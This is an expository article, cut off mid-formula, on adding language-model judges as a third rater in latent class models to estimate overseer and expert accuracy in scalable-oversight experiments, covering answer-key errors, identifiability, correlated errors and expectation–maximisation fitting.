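# Adding language-model judges as extra raters to estimate the accuracy of overseers and experts

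## Scoring overseers against experts who also make mistakes

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose knowledge or skill exceeds that of the people checking them. To test a proposed solution, researchers ask a person without specialist knowledge, the overseer, to answer hard questions with an AI system's help, then count the correct answers. The answer key comes from experts, who also make mistakes, so the score depends on both the overseer and the key.

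Medical statisticians faced the same problem with diagnostic tests. They developed the latent class model, which estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests at once without comparing them to a perfect one. It usually needs at least three sources of answers, and most oversight experiments have only two. A language model could cheaply supply a third, provided it does not simply repeat the others' mistakes.

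### The experiment and its three parties

Most of these experiments descend from a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name refers to an AI model whose ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of specialists. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version. Their design has three parties:

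- the overseer, who means well but lacks the knowledge to do the task alone;
- the AI model, which has much of that knowledge but gives unreliable answers;
- the expert, who stays out of the way until the end and then establishes how well the overseer did.

In one of their two tasks, participants answered four-option questions from MMLU, a large set of school, university and professional exam questions. They could chat with the model however they liked and restart the conversation if they suspected its output was false. Participants averaged 57% on their own and 75% with the model. The model alone scored 57% when asked directly and 66% with the best prompting the researchers tried. The participant averages come from only four people, who each answered 100 questions per condition. The researchers dropped a fifth participant, who had scored 84% unaided, because the design called for non-experts.

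The results also list experts at 90%, but no expert took part, so the experiment measured only the other two parties. Bowman and colleagues deliberately simplified the design by using MMLU's existing answer key in place of an expert. The 90% is the score MMLU's creators assumed a committee of experts would get.

Newer experiments also rely on an answer key. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 non-experts two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after a conversation with a model that was itself right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better to copy its answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known technologies, with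 one true and one false statement in each pair. Reading a debate between two copies of an AI model raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) restates the three roles and still defines the expert as someone who can reliably evaluate the output.

### How often experts are wrong

Some of the best figures on expert error come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that oversight researchers have also used. Specialists answered questions written by other specialists in the same field, and their answers matched the writer's key 65% of the time. In a quarter of the mismatches, the person answering later described the mistake they had made. Counting those cases as agreement with the key raises the figure to 74%. On the remaining 26% of questions, the two specialists disagree and either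 could be wrong, so 26% is a rough upper limit on the share of faulty questions, not an estimate of it.

AI developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a filtered subset containing only questions that both checking specialists got right, or that one got right while the other made a demonstrable mistake. This filter should catch most wrong answer keys, but not those where both specialists repeat the question writer's mistake, because their answers then agree with the key.

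MMLU had no comparable filter, and auditors later found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. Virology is an extreme case, but assuming that an experts' answer key is right 90% of the time is not pessimistic for hard questions.

### What an imperfect key does to a score

Take 100 questions with two options each. The overseer is right on 80 of them and the expert on 90, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. On average the questions divide like this:

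| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 72 | 8 |
| Overseer wrong | 18 | 2 |

The researchers cannot see this table, only whether the two answers match. The answers match when both people are right, but also when both are wrong, because a two-option question has only one wrong answer. The overseer therefore scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, six points below the true accuracy of 80%. (The match with GPQA's 74% is a coincidence.) Of every 100 answers, the overseer loses credit for eight correct ones and gets credit for two that are wrong. With four options, the score falls slightly further, to about 73% if wrong answers spread evenly, because two people who are both wrong will often pick different wrong answers.

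More generally, an overseer with accuracy p, scored against an expert with accuracy q, gets

score = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

When q is 0.9, each point of real improvement raises the measured score by only 0.8 points, and a perfect overseer scores 90%. This is a problem for research that aims for oversight that keeps working past the level of the best experts, because an overseer loses points whenever it is right and the expert is wrong.

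If errors are independent, mistakes in the answer key shrink the differences between methods uniformly and leave their ranking unchanged, which may be enough for researchers who mostly want to compare methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the key in Recchia and colleagues' experiment were 90% accurate. The participants' true accuracy would then be about 56% without assistance and 76% with it, rather than the measured 55% and 71%, and the model's would be about 81% rather than 75%. The gain from assistance would be 20 points instead of 16, and the model would still be the most accurate.

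The reply fails when errors are not independent. In the same example, the overseer is right on 80 of 100 questions and the expert on 90. If the expert's ten mistakes all fall on questions the overseer also gets wrong, they agree on 90 questions. If their mistakes never coincide, they agree on 70. The overseer can therefore score anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap, and a method that steers overseers towards the expert's misconceptions will look better than one that steers them towards the truth.

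A single accuracy figure can also hide a tendency to make one kind of error more than another. Many oversight tasks ask for a yes or no, such as whether a piece of AI-written code contains a flaw. For these, statisticians split the accuracy of a rater (anyone or anything that gives an answer on each item) into two figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the rater calls positive, here the share of flawed programs it flags. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the rater calls negative, here the share of sound programs it passes. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, show that if the rater does better than chance and its errors are independent of the reference's, an imperfect reference never makes either figure look too high and usually makes both look too low.

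The size of this underestimate depends on how common positives are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are flawed, the overseer has 80% sensitivity and specificity, and the expert has 90% for both. The expert flags 90 of the flawed programs and 90 of the 900 sound ones. The overseer flags 72 of those 90 flawed programs and 18 of those 90 sound ones. Scored against the expert, the overseer therefore catches 90 of 180 flaws, an apparent sensitivity of 50% instead of 80%. Overall agreement is still 74%, and apparent specificity is 79%, close to the true 80%. When flaws are rare, scoring against even a good expert can greatly understate how well an overseer catches them.

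### Estimating accuracy without a perfect key

We don't know the expert's accuracy, which would make the distortion easy to correct. The formula above gives the same 74% whether the expert is 90% accurate and the overseer 80%, or the reverse.

A latent class model treats the true answer as something nobody observes ("latent" means hidden) and gives no rater the status of a key. Every rater has an unknown sensitivity and specificity, and the positives make up an unknown share of the items, called the prevalence. The model works out how often each pattern of answers should occur for given values of these unknowns, and then looks for the values that best reproduce the patterns in the data. With three raters, the share of items that all three call positive should be

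η × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − η) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃),

where η is the prevalence and Se and Sp are each rater's sensitivity and specificity. The first product covers items that really are positive, the second covers items on which all three are wrong. Medical researchers use the method routinely. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*, for instance, applies it to women in Cameroon with three imperfect tests for a parasitic disease: a genetic test on a swab, microscopy of urine, and a visual examination.

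Multiplying the raters' figures together is valid only under conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Two good raters will still agree most of the time, because both are usually right; the assumption concerns only their mistakes. Subtil and colleagues call it questionable in many practical situations. Two medical tests may fail on the same patients because they share a biological basis, or because both catch severe cases and miss mild ones. Difficult questions could similarly cause raters in an oversight experiment to make mistakes together.

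In annotation work, where people label data for machine learning, these models derive from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their problem was also medical. Patient records contain measurement errors, and the true response is often unavailable. Their model handles questions with more than two possible answers and gives every observer a separate set of error rates. The error rates depend on the true answers, and the best guess at the true answers depends on the error rates, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the two. It can start from a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's. It estimates each observer's error rates against those answers, recomputes how probable each answer is while giving more weight to the observers who now look reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely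 change. Dawid and Skene describe this method as slow but sure.

### A language model as the missing rater

The third rater could be another expert, but experts are expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, at nearly $100 an hour for the people who wrote and checked the questions. A language model can answer the same questions for a tiny fraction of that. The proposal is to have a language model answer every item in the experiment and to enter it in the latent class model as a rater alongside the overseer and the expert. A language model used this way is called a model judge. Its answers do not replace the key or determine who is right, and the latent class model estimates its error rates along with those of the other raters.

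In *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, Evans (2022) took much the same approach to ordinary classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes. To evaluate a classifier on unlabeled data, Evans suggests building a second one solely for the evaluation and applying the medical method to the pair, using prior knowledge of their accuracy to make up for the missing third source. Evans adds that the two should work on different principles so that they do not err for the same reasons.

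The judges' competence is now less of a concern than Evans's condition. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models score too near the top for their scores to distinguish them. Evans's condition is harder to meet because language models learn from much the same text and may repeat one another's mistakes.

Suppose half the items are positive, the expert has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the overseer and the model judge each have 80%. If all three err independently, a unanimous "positive" is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If the model judge always gives the overseer's answer, a unanimous "positive" is wrong 2.7% of the time, the same as with no model judge. A latent class model that assumes independence would still treat the judge's answer as independent evidence. If several model judges made the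 same mistake, it could even identify the expert as the unreliable rater.

There is some evidence that language models share mistakes. Carro and colleagues also tried panels of language models in place of human overseers, and none of their methods for combining the answers significantly improved accuracy, even as the panels grew. Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could other things. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that two models may agree with each other while neither agrees with a specialist, and reports that a leading model without special calibration fell far short of expert consensus. That comparison assumes the consensus is correct, an assumption that a latent class model is meant to avoid. Shared errors can also make the expert look more accurate, because a model that has picked up misconceptions common among question writers will confirm a wrong answer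 key.

For a few GPQA Diamond questions, the two explanations are hard to separate. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical screen to flag suspicious items in several benchmarks, including 6 of the 165 GPQA questions it covers. On the flagged questions, weaker models typically answer almost at random, while stronger ones converge on an answer that differs from the key. The key may be wrong, or the stronger models may all have chosen a wrong option that the question writer deliberately made tempting. The audit counts the keys as correct because people outside the field cannot reliably tell which explanation is right. A latent class model that included those stronger models as independent raters would probably treat their shared answer as correct.

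## Why two raters are too few and a third can be enough

A latent class model can recover raters' accuracy only if the data provide at least as many free numbers as the model has unknowns. Two raters who answer yes or no produce four patterns: both yes, both no, and two kinds of disagreement. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so only three are free. The model has five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. More generally, if errors are independent, R raters provide 2^R − 1 free numbers for 2R + 1 unknowns.

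| Yes/no raters | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. With two raters, neither accuracy is identified. The 74% agreement between expert and overseer is consistent with accuracies of 90% and 80% in either order, with both people being about 85% accurate, and with a perfect expert and a 74% accurate overseer. Researchers implicitly assume the last of these when they use the expert's answers as the answer key. Asking more questions would measure the agreement rate more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

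### Two raters and two populations

Criminal trials pose the same problem. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, discusses 411 American burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s, in which researchers recorded both the jury's and the judge's verdicts. Nobody knows for certain which defendants were guilty, so judge and jury are two fallible raters whose verdicts give three free numbers for estimating five unknowns.

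The statisticians Gastwirth and Sinclair got around the shortage by analyzing burglary and car theft separately. They let the share of guilty defendants differ between the two crimes, but assumed that neither the judges' nor the juries' error rates changed with the crime. Each crime's table of verdicts gives three free numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences.

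The design comes from Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), which compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district and a sanatorium. Their model estimated that the prevalence was 3% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found similar rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, but that comparison checks only the missed cases, not the false alarms.

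The trials gave much weaker results. Gastwirth and Sinclair estimated that judges would convict 0% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. Spencer's own model of 271 more recent trials, which also used ratings of the strength of the evidence, gave 37%. One likely reason for the huge standard error is that the shares of guilty defendants in burglary and car-theft trials probably differ less than tuberculosis rates in a school and a sanatorium. The Hui–Walter design gets its information from the difference in prevalence, so a second population with the same prevalence would add none.

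An oversight experiment could use the design with two batches of programs, one with many flaws and one with few. But the flaws would have to be equally hard to spot in both batches, and the overseer would have to be equally suspicious of both, which is unlikely if they notice that one has many more flaws. Slote and Lee, in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to machine classifiers and propose splitting the data statistically when there is no natural second population. An artificial split provides as many equations as unknowns, but it gives no reason to expect equal error rates in the two halves.

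### Solving for three raters

A third rater removes the need for a second population. The solution is easiest to understand when every rater is as accurate on positive items as on negative ones. Researchers can make this true for two-option questions by shuffling the order of the options, unless a rater tends to favour one position.

Write each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, and do the same for the true answer, T. Multiplying a rater's answer by T gives +1 when the rater is right and −1 when the rater is wrong. The average of this product over all items is

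r = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right.

Nobody can compute r directly, because T is unknown. But now multiply two raters' answers, x₁ and x₂, by each other. Since T² is always 1,

x₁ × x₂ = (x₁T) × (x₂T).

The left-hand side doesn't involve T. Its average, c₁₂, is simply the share of items on which the two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree. On the right are the two raters' right-or-wrong records. If their errors are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so

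c₁₂ = r₁ × r₂.

With two raters this is one equation with two unknowns. A third rater adds c₁₃ = r₁ × r₃ and c₂₃ = r₂ × r₃. Multiplying the two equations that contain r₁ and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels everything else:

r₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose the expert is 90% accurate, the overseer 80% and the model judge 85%, so that their values of r are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The researchers see only how often each pair agrees:

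| Pair | Agreement | c |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and overseer | 74% | 0.48 |
| Expert and model judge | 78% | 0.56 |
| Overseer and model judge | 71% | 0.42 |

For the expert, 0.48 × 0.56 / 0.42 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the overseer (80% accuracy) and 0.7 for the model judge (85%), so all three accuracies can be calculated from the three agreement rates without an answer key.

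In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this formula to train machine-learning systems on labels from many sources that are easy to set up but unreliable, such as keyword rules. With more than three sources, they solve for three at a time and take the mean or median of the results. This arithmetic replaces the repeated rounds of estimation in methods like Dawid and Skene's.

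The model judge can be less accurate than the people it helps to assess. With unlimited data, a judge that is right 60% of the time would also return 90% for the expert. With a realistic number of questions, however, a weak judge is nearly useless. On 200 questions, an agreement rate can easily be off by three percentage points. If the measured agreement between the overseer and the 85% judge is three points too low, the estimate of the expert's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. With the 60% judge, the same error raises the estimate to an impossible 107%. This happens because the formula divides by c₂₃, which is so small when the judge is barely better than chance that ordinary sampling error can change it by a large fraction.

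### The general solution

Raters are often better at one kind of item than the other. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out the solution for this case, with three raters and separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. Code the answers as 1 and 0, and let p₁ be the share of items that rater 1 calls positive. Let s₁₂ be the covariance of raters 1 and 2, which is the share of items both call positive minus p₁ × p₂. It is zero if their answers are unrelated. Then define

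C₁ = s₁₂ × s₁₃ / s₂₃,

which has the same form as the formula for r₁². Given the prevalence η, rater 1's figures are

Se₁ = p₁ + √C₁ × √((1 − η)/η),

1 − Sp₁ = p₁ − √C₁ × √(η/(1 − η)).

If rater 1 ignored the items and said "yes" at random, it would say it equally often for positives and negatives, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate would both equal p₁. The more rater 1's answers vary with the other two raters' answers, the further the formulas estimate its sensitivity to be above p₁ and its false-positive rate below it. The reasoning, as Pepe and Janes point out, is that under independence two raters' answers can be related only because both reflect the truth.

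The prevalence comes from the one piece of data not yet used, how all three raters' answers vary together. Let t be the average of (Y₁ − p₁)(Y₂ − p₂)(Y₃ − p₃), where Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are the three answers to an item, and let V = t / √(s₁₂ × s₁₃ × s₂₃). Then

η = ½ × (1 − V / √(V² + 4)).

Pepe and Janes wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends on V alone. One explanation is that V equals the skewness of the hidden true answers, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. Independent errors weaken the pairwise and three-way relationships by factors that cancel out in V. V is zero when half the items are positive (η = ½) and large when positives are rare (η is small). In the running example with half the items positive, √C₁ is 0.4 for the expert, so the sensitivity comes out at 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is the correct value.

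### When the solution is unique

Seven numbers for seven unknowns do not guarantee a single solution, but a theorem Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s gives a condition that does for three raters. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) applied the theorem to latent class models. Each rater has one row of answer probabilities for each possible true answer. A yes/no rater has two rows, (Se, 1 − Se) for positives and (1 − Sp, Sp) for negatives. The rater's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. For a yes/no rater, it is 2 if the rows differ and 1 if they are the same, which means the rater is as likely to say yes to a negative as to a positive. With m possible true answers, the solution is unique if the three raters' ranks add up to at least 2m + 2.

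For yes/no items the threshold is 6, which three raters just reach if each distinguishes positives from negatives to some degree. Allman and colleagues call this generic identifiability because identification can fail only for a vanishingly small share of the possible parameter values. The true values can still be close to values where it can fail, as with the 60% judge.

Three raters are also enough for four-option questions such as those in MMLU and GPQA. The threshold is then 10, and three raters with rank 4 each total 12. The data provide 63 free numbers for 39 unknowns, so some are left over for checking the model.

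The solution is unique except that subtracting every accuracy from 100% gives a second one. In the running example, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 15% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 85%, because raters who are usually wrong about a yes/no question also agree with each other. Statisticians call this label swapping, since exchanging the names "positive" and "negative" for the hidden classes leaves the observed data unchanged. Hui and Walter's solution has the same ambiguity. Researchers choose between the two versions by assuming that raters do better than chance.

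That assumption should be no stronger than necessary. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) requires only that a language model's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1, so one of them can exceed one half. On a benchmark about whether a response matches a reference answer, the smallest model it evaluates accepts 79% of the wrong responses and about 88% of the right ones. Its answers therefore still carry a little information, but requiring both error rates to be below one half would exclude it.

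Having more data than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution either. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) say in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* that it is commonly believed to, although the statistician Leo Goodman had refuted this in 1974. Goodman's counterexample has four yes/no raters and three hidden classes. A researcher might want a third class for programs that are neither clearly sound nor clearly flawed. Goodman's model has 14 unknowns and the data supply 15 free numbers, yet infinitely many solutions fit equally well, because the patterns it can produce vary in only 13 dimensions. Five raters would be enough, by Allman and colleagues' results.

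### A perfect fit that proves nothing

All of these results assume independent errors, and with three yes/no raters the data can hardly ever show that the assumption is false. The model has seven adjustable numbers and the data have seven free numbers to match, so it normally fits them exactly. Here is what the researchers would see in the running example, with the number of items on which the expert is wrong if the three raters err independently:

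| Pattern | Items per 1,000 | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 615 | 3 |
| Expert disagrees with the other two | 95 | 68 |
| Overseer disagrees with the other two | 165 | 12 |
| Model judge disagrees with the other two | 125 | 17 |

Suppose instead that the expert is never wrong, the overseer is 74% accurate and the model judge is 78% accurate. If their errors were independent, the overseer and the judge would both be wrong on about 57 items in 1,000, but suppose they share some misconceptions and are both wrong on 95. The counts in the middle column are then exactly the same as in the first case, where the expert is wrong on 100 items, so no analysis of the three sets of answers can distinguish the two cases. The expert disagrees with both the overseer and the judge on 95 items. In the first case most of these are the expert's errors, and in the second they are all errors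 that the overseer and the judge share.

Some tables would reveal the failure. *Tensors of Nonnegative Rank Two* (Allman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2013) proved that the three-rater model places only inequalities on the data, no equations. If every pair of raters tends to agree overall, then no pair may tend to disagree among the items that the third rater calls positive, or among those the third calls negative. This condition is easy to meet. In the running example, the table would still pass if the overseer and the judge shared so many mistakes that they agreed on 92% of items instead of 71%.

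Pepe and Janes give a real example in which a reference measure supplied the truth. Three hearing tests on 666 subjects produced eight counts, which the latent class model reproduces exactly. The model estimated the first test's sensitivity at 84% and the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, but the reference measure, which the model had not used, gave 66% and 42%. Pepe and Janes also used the reference to test independence directly, and found that it clearly failed. They "caution strongly" against using the method with only three tests, and they add in the abstract of the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

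The Hui–Walter design has the same weakness. Slote and Lee suggest checking independence with a goodness-of-fit test, but two classifiers and two populations give only six numbers to estimate six unknowns, so the test has almost no power to detect a violation.

Adding a second model judge makes four raters, which give 15 free numbers for 9 unknowns. A simple way to use the six extra numbers is to estimate the expert's accuracy from several different trios with the product formula and compare the results. If the estimates differ by more than chance allows, some raters' errors are not independent. Matching estimates are weaker evidence of independence, because the reinterpretation above works for any number of raters. One can always assume the expert is infallible, treat every disagreement as another rater's mistake, and attribute any remaining patterns in those mistakes to shared misconceptions.

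Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider the extreme case for panels of language models, allowing their errors to depend on each other in any way. Without further restrictions, every prevalence from 0 to 100% is compatible with any data, however many models are on the panel. To see why, suppose the models produce the same mixture of answers for positive items as for negative ones. Their answers then carry no information about the truth, so any prevalence fits. Nobody would believe this of a competent model, but assuming that positive items draw positive answers at least as often as negative items do doesn't rule it out, because the two rates could be equal. Chen and colleagues obtain informative bounds only by using outside evidence of how accurate the panel's answers are.

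## How a language model is used as a rater

The formulas for three raters apply to a model judge's answers in the same way as to any other rater's, so researchers have to collect all the answers under the same conditions. The judge's answers then fill one more column in a table with a row for each item and a column for each rater.

### Collecting the answers

The judge receives the same question and options as the expert and the overseer, and picks one option for every item. It does not see either person's answer or the overseer's conversation with an AI assistant. If it saw the expert's answer and was influenced by it, it would repeat some of the expert's mistakes, and the latent class model would treat the agreement as evidence that those answers were correct.

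*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind of anchoring. Three models scored whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing. When the prompt revealed a pair's label, the models' scores correlated well with human scores on non-matching pairs (0.78 to 0.87) but poorly on matching ones (0.23 to 0.41). The evidence is modest because the human scores for matching pairs were nearly all high and may have varied too little for any judge's scores to correlate well with them.

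The judge should also answer the question itself instead of grading someone else's answer, which can be much harder. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Yichi Zhang and Ignacio Martinez asked seven freely downloadable models whether responses to reasoning questions were correct, with and without a reference answer in the prompt. On the harder of two question sets, every model accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones when it had no reference answer. These models were small, and the best current ones would do much better, but grading well with a reference answer doesn't show that a model can serve as a blind rater.

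Language models also sometimes fail to give a usable answer. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged one another's output, and 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. When the researchers recovered about two thirds of these, the majority vote's largest error in estimating how often a model's output was valid fell from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points. A latent class model can treat unusable verdicts as missing and rely on the other raters' answers for those items. This is safe only if whether a verdict is missing is unrelated to whether the judge would have been right, so it is better to ask the judge again.

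### One pass of the fitting procedure

The usual way to fit the model is expectation–maximisation, the alternating procedure of Dawid and Skene. In the running example, the expert is 90% accurate, the overseer 80% and the model judge 85%. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that half the items are positive and that each rater is equally accurate on positive and negative items.

The procedure starts by provisionally treating the majority's answer as correct on every item. The expert disagrees with the majority on 95 of 1,000 items, the overseer on 165 and the judge on 125, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 90.5%, 83.5% and 87.5%. All three are too high because the majority is sometimes wrong.

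The expectation step uses these estimates to calculate how likely the majority is to be right. On the 95 items where the expert disagrees with both other raters, either the expert is wrong and the others are right, which has probability 0.095 × 0.835 × 0.875 = 0.069, or the expert is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.905 × 0.165 × 0.125 = 0.019. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.019), or about 79%.

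| Pattern | Items per 1,000 | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 615 | 99.7% |
| Expert alone | 95 | 79% |
| Overseer alone | 165 | 93% |
| Model judge alone | 125 | 87% |

The maximisation step then recounts each rater's mistakes in fractions. The expert is assigned 0.79 of a mistake for each of the 95 items where the expert stands alone, 0.07 for each of the 165 where the overseer stands alone, 0.13 for each of the 125 where the judge stands alone, and 0.003 for each unanimous item. The total is about 104 mistakes, which gives an estimated accuracy of 89.6%. The overseer's estimate falls to 80.9% and the judge's to 85.7%. Another pass gives 89.6% for the expert, 80.3% for the overseer and 85.3% for the judge, and further passes approach the true values.

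With separate sensitivities and specificities, the expectation step computes two products for each item:

A = η × (Se for each rater who said yes, 1 − Se for each who said no),

B = (1 − η) × (1 − Sp for each rater who said yes, Sp for each who said no).

The item is positive with probability A / (A + B). A rater's new sensitivity is the sum of these probabilities over the items the rater called positive, divided by their sum over all items. Specificity works the same way for negatives, and the new prevalence is the average probability.

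Bayesian sampling produces a range of plausible values for each unknown, whereas expectation–maximisation produces a single best estimate. The researcher first specifies a prior, meaning how plausible each value is before seeing the data. In a simple version, each pass then makes random draws where expectation–maximisation would take averages. It draws a true answer for every item, choosing the majority's answer 79% of the time when only the expert disagrees, and then draws new accuracies that are plausible given those answers. The spread of the draws over thousands of passes shows how uncertain each accuracy is.

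Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, fitted such a model using four runs, each with 10,000 tuning passes followed by 10,000 further passes. Their prior gave each judge a 75% chance of being right more than half the time on each kind of item. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) uses a similar prior for people labelling the moral content of texts. These priors favour the solution in which raters are usually right over the same solution with the labels swapped, but still allow for a poor rater.

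A prior can also make up for missing raters. *Accuracy of an AI-based automated plate reading mobile application* uses a Bayesian latent class model to compare an AI reading of bacterial cultures from cows with a second reading, and assumes that the two readings' errors are independent. With only two readings of one population, the results would depend on the prior no matter how much data was collected.

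### Better than chance on both kinds of item

A judge needs to answer yes much more often for positive items than for negative ones. The gap between the two rates equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. Zhang and Martinez's fits barely separated right responses from wrong ones when this gap was below 0.2, but separated them well when it was above 0.8. Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating the gap from a small labelled sample before relying on a fit without labels.

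The overall accuracy of Jain and colleagues' judges concealed how small the gap was between the rates at which they accepted valid and invalid feedback. The 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then classified all the feedback, including their own, as valid or invalid. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a tendency Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias.

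Only about 7.5% of the checked feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right 91% of the time, but the gap between its acceptance rates for valid and invalid feedback is only 0.21. That is about the same gap as for the judge with 60% accuracy on both kinds of item, which was nearly useless with 200 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge, and caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback. These rates imply an overall accuracy of only about 82% but a gap of 0.37, which makes Gemini the more informative judge.

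Newer judges can have the same weakness. *The RAT* (2026) reports that a judge of systems that look up documents before answering had high sensitivity but a substantial false-positive rate. It concludes that large numbers of labels from such a judge cannot replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

A latent class model can handle a judge that approves too readily if it estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity separately. If it uses a single accuracy for each rater, its estimates can be far off. Suppose half of a set of programs are flawed. The expert is right on 90% of both the sound and the flawed programs. The overseer passes 95% of the sound programs and catches 60% of the flawed ones, for an accuracy of 77.5%. The judge passes 96% and catches 25%. The raters' errors are independent within each kind of program. With unlimited data, the single-accuracy formula estimates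 the expert's accuracy at 73% and the overseer's at 99%. The overseer and the judge both make most of their mistakes on flawed programs, so they often agree when they are wrong, and this agreement raises their estimated accuracy. A model with separate rates would recover the correct figures.

The pattern of answers across items is also essential. Jain and colleagues tried to estimate the judges' error rates from the share of each model's feedback that each judge accepted. This gave them 196 shares for 42 unknowns, but without any human labels their estimates of how much feedback was valid were off by up to 15.8 percentage points. The extra numbers don't help, because the expected share is

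(1 − Sp) + gap × (true share of valid feedback).

Different sets of true shares can produce the same observed shares, because adjusting the judges' error rates can offset a shift or stretch applied to all the true shares together. A latent class model avoids this problem by using data on which items each judge accepted, which the shares don't include.

### Error rates that hold across items

The model assigns each judge one sensitivity and one specificity for the whole set of items, and these values may not carry over to another set. In a study by Gao and colleagues, judges compared texts from two generators. When asked only for scores, Gemini 1.0 Pro agreed with people on 78% of the comparisons in which people preferred one generator's text and on 53% of those in which they preferred the other's, even after the researchers corrected for the order of presentation. They attribute the difference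 to the generators' unequal quality, since a judge more easily recognises a win by the stronger one.

A judge's accuracy can vary from item to item without harm if the other raters' accuracy doesn't vary in the same way. For example, a judge that is right on 95% of one half of the questions and 75% of the other half has an average accuracy of 85%. The latent class model will recover that average as long as the other raters don't find the same half harder. If they do, the raters will tend to make mistakes on the same questions, which violates conditional independence. Adjusting for the judge's own ratings of item difficulty removes only part of the problem. In Zhang and Martinez's experiment, this adjustment removed between 0% and 35% of the excess variation in the models' errors.

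### Ten answers from one model

Two answers from the same model to the same question are especially likely to share an error, because whatever makes the question hard for the model affects both. A researcher therefore can't get more useful raters by asking one model repeatedly. The answers could vary, because language models choose their words partly at random, but ten columns of answers from one model would mostly repeat each other.

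Zhang and Martinez tested seven models as judges on 150 items from a balanced question set, where about half the responses were correct, and 100 items from a harder set, where 24% were correct. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. One prompt included a reference answer, another included it and also asked for a difficulty rating, and the third left it out. Human labels served as the ground truth.

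Let ρ be the correlation between two answers from one model to the same item, among items with the same true label. Then N answers carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

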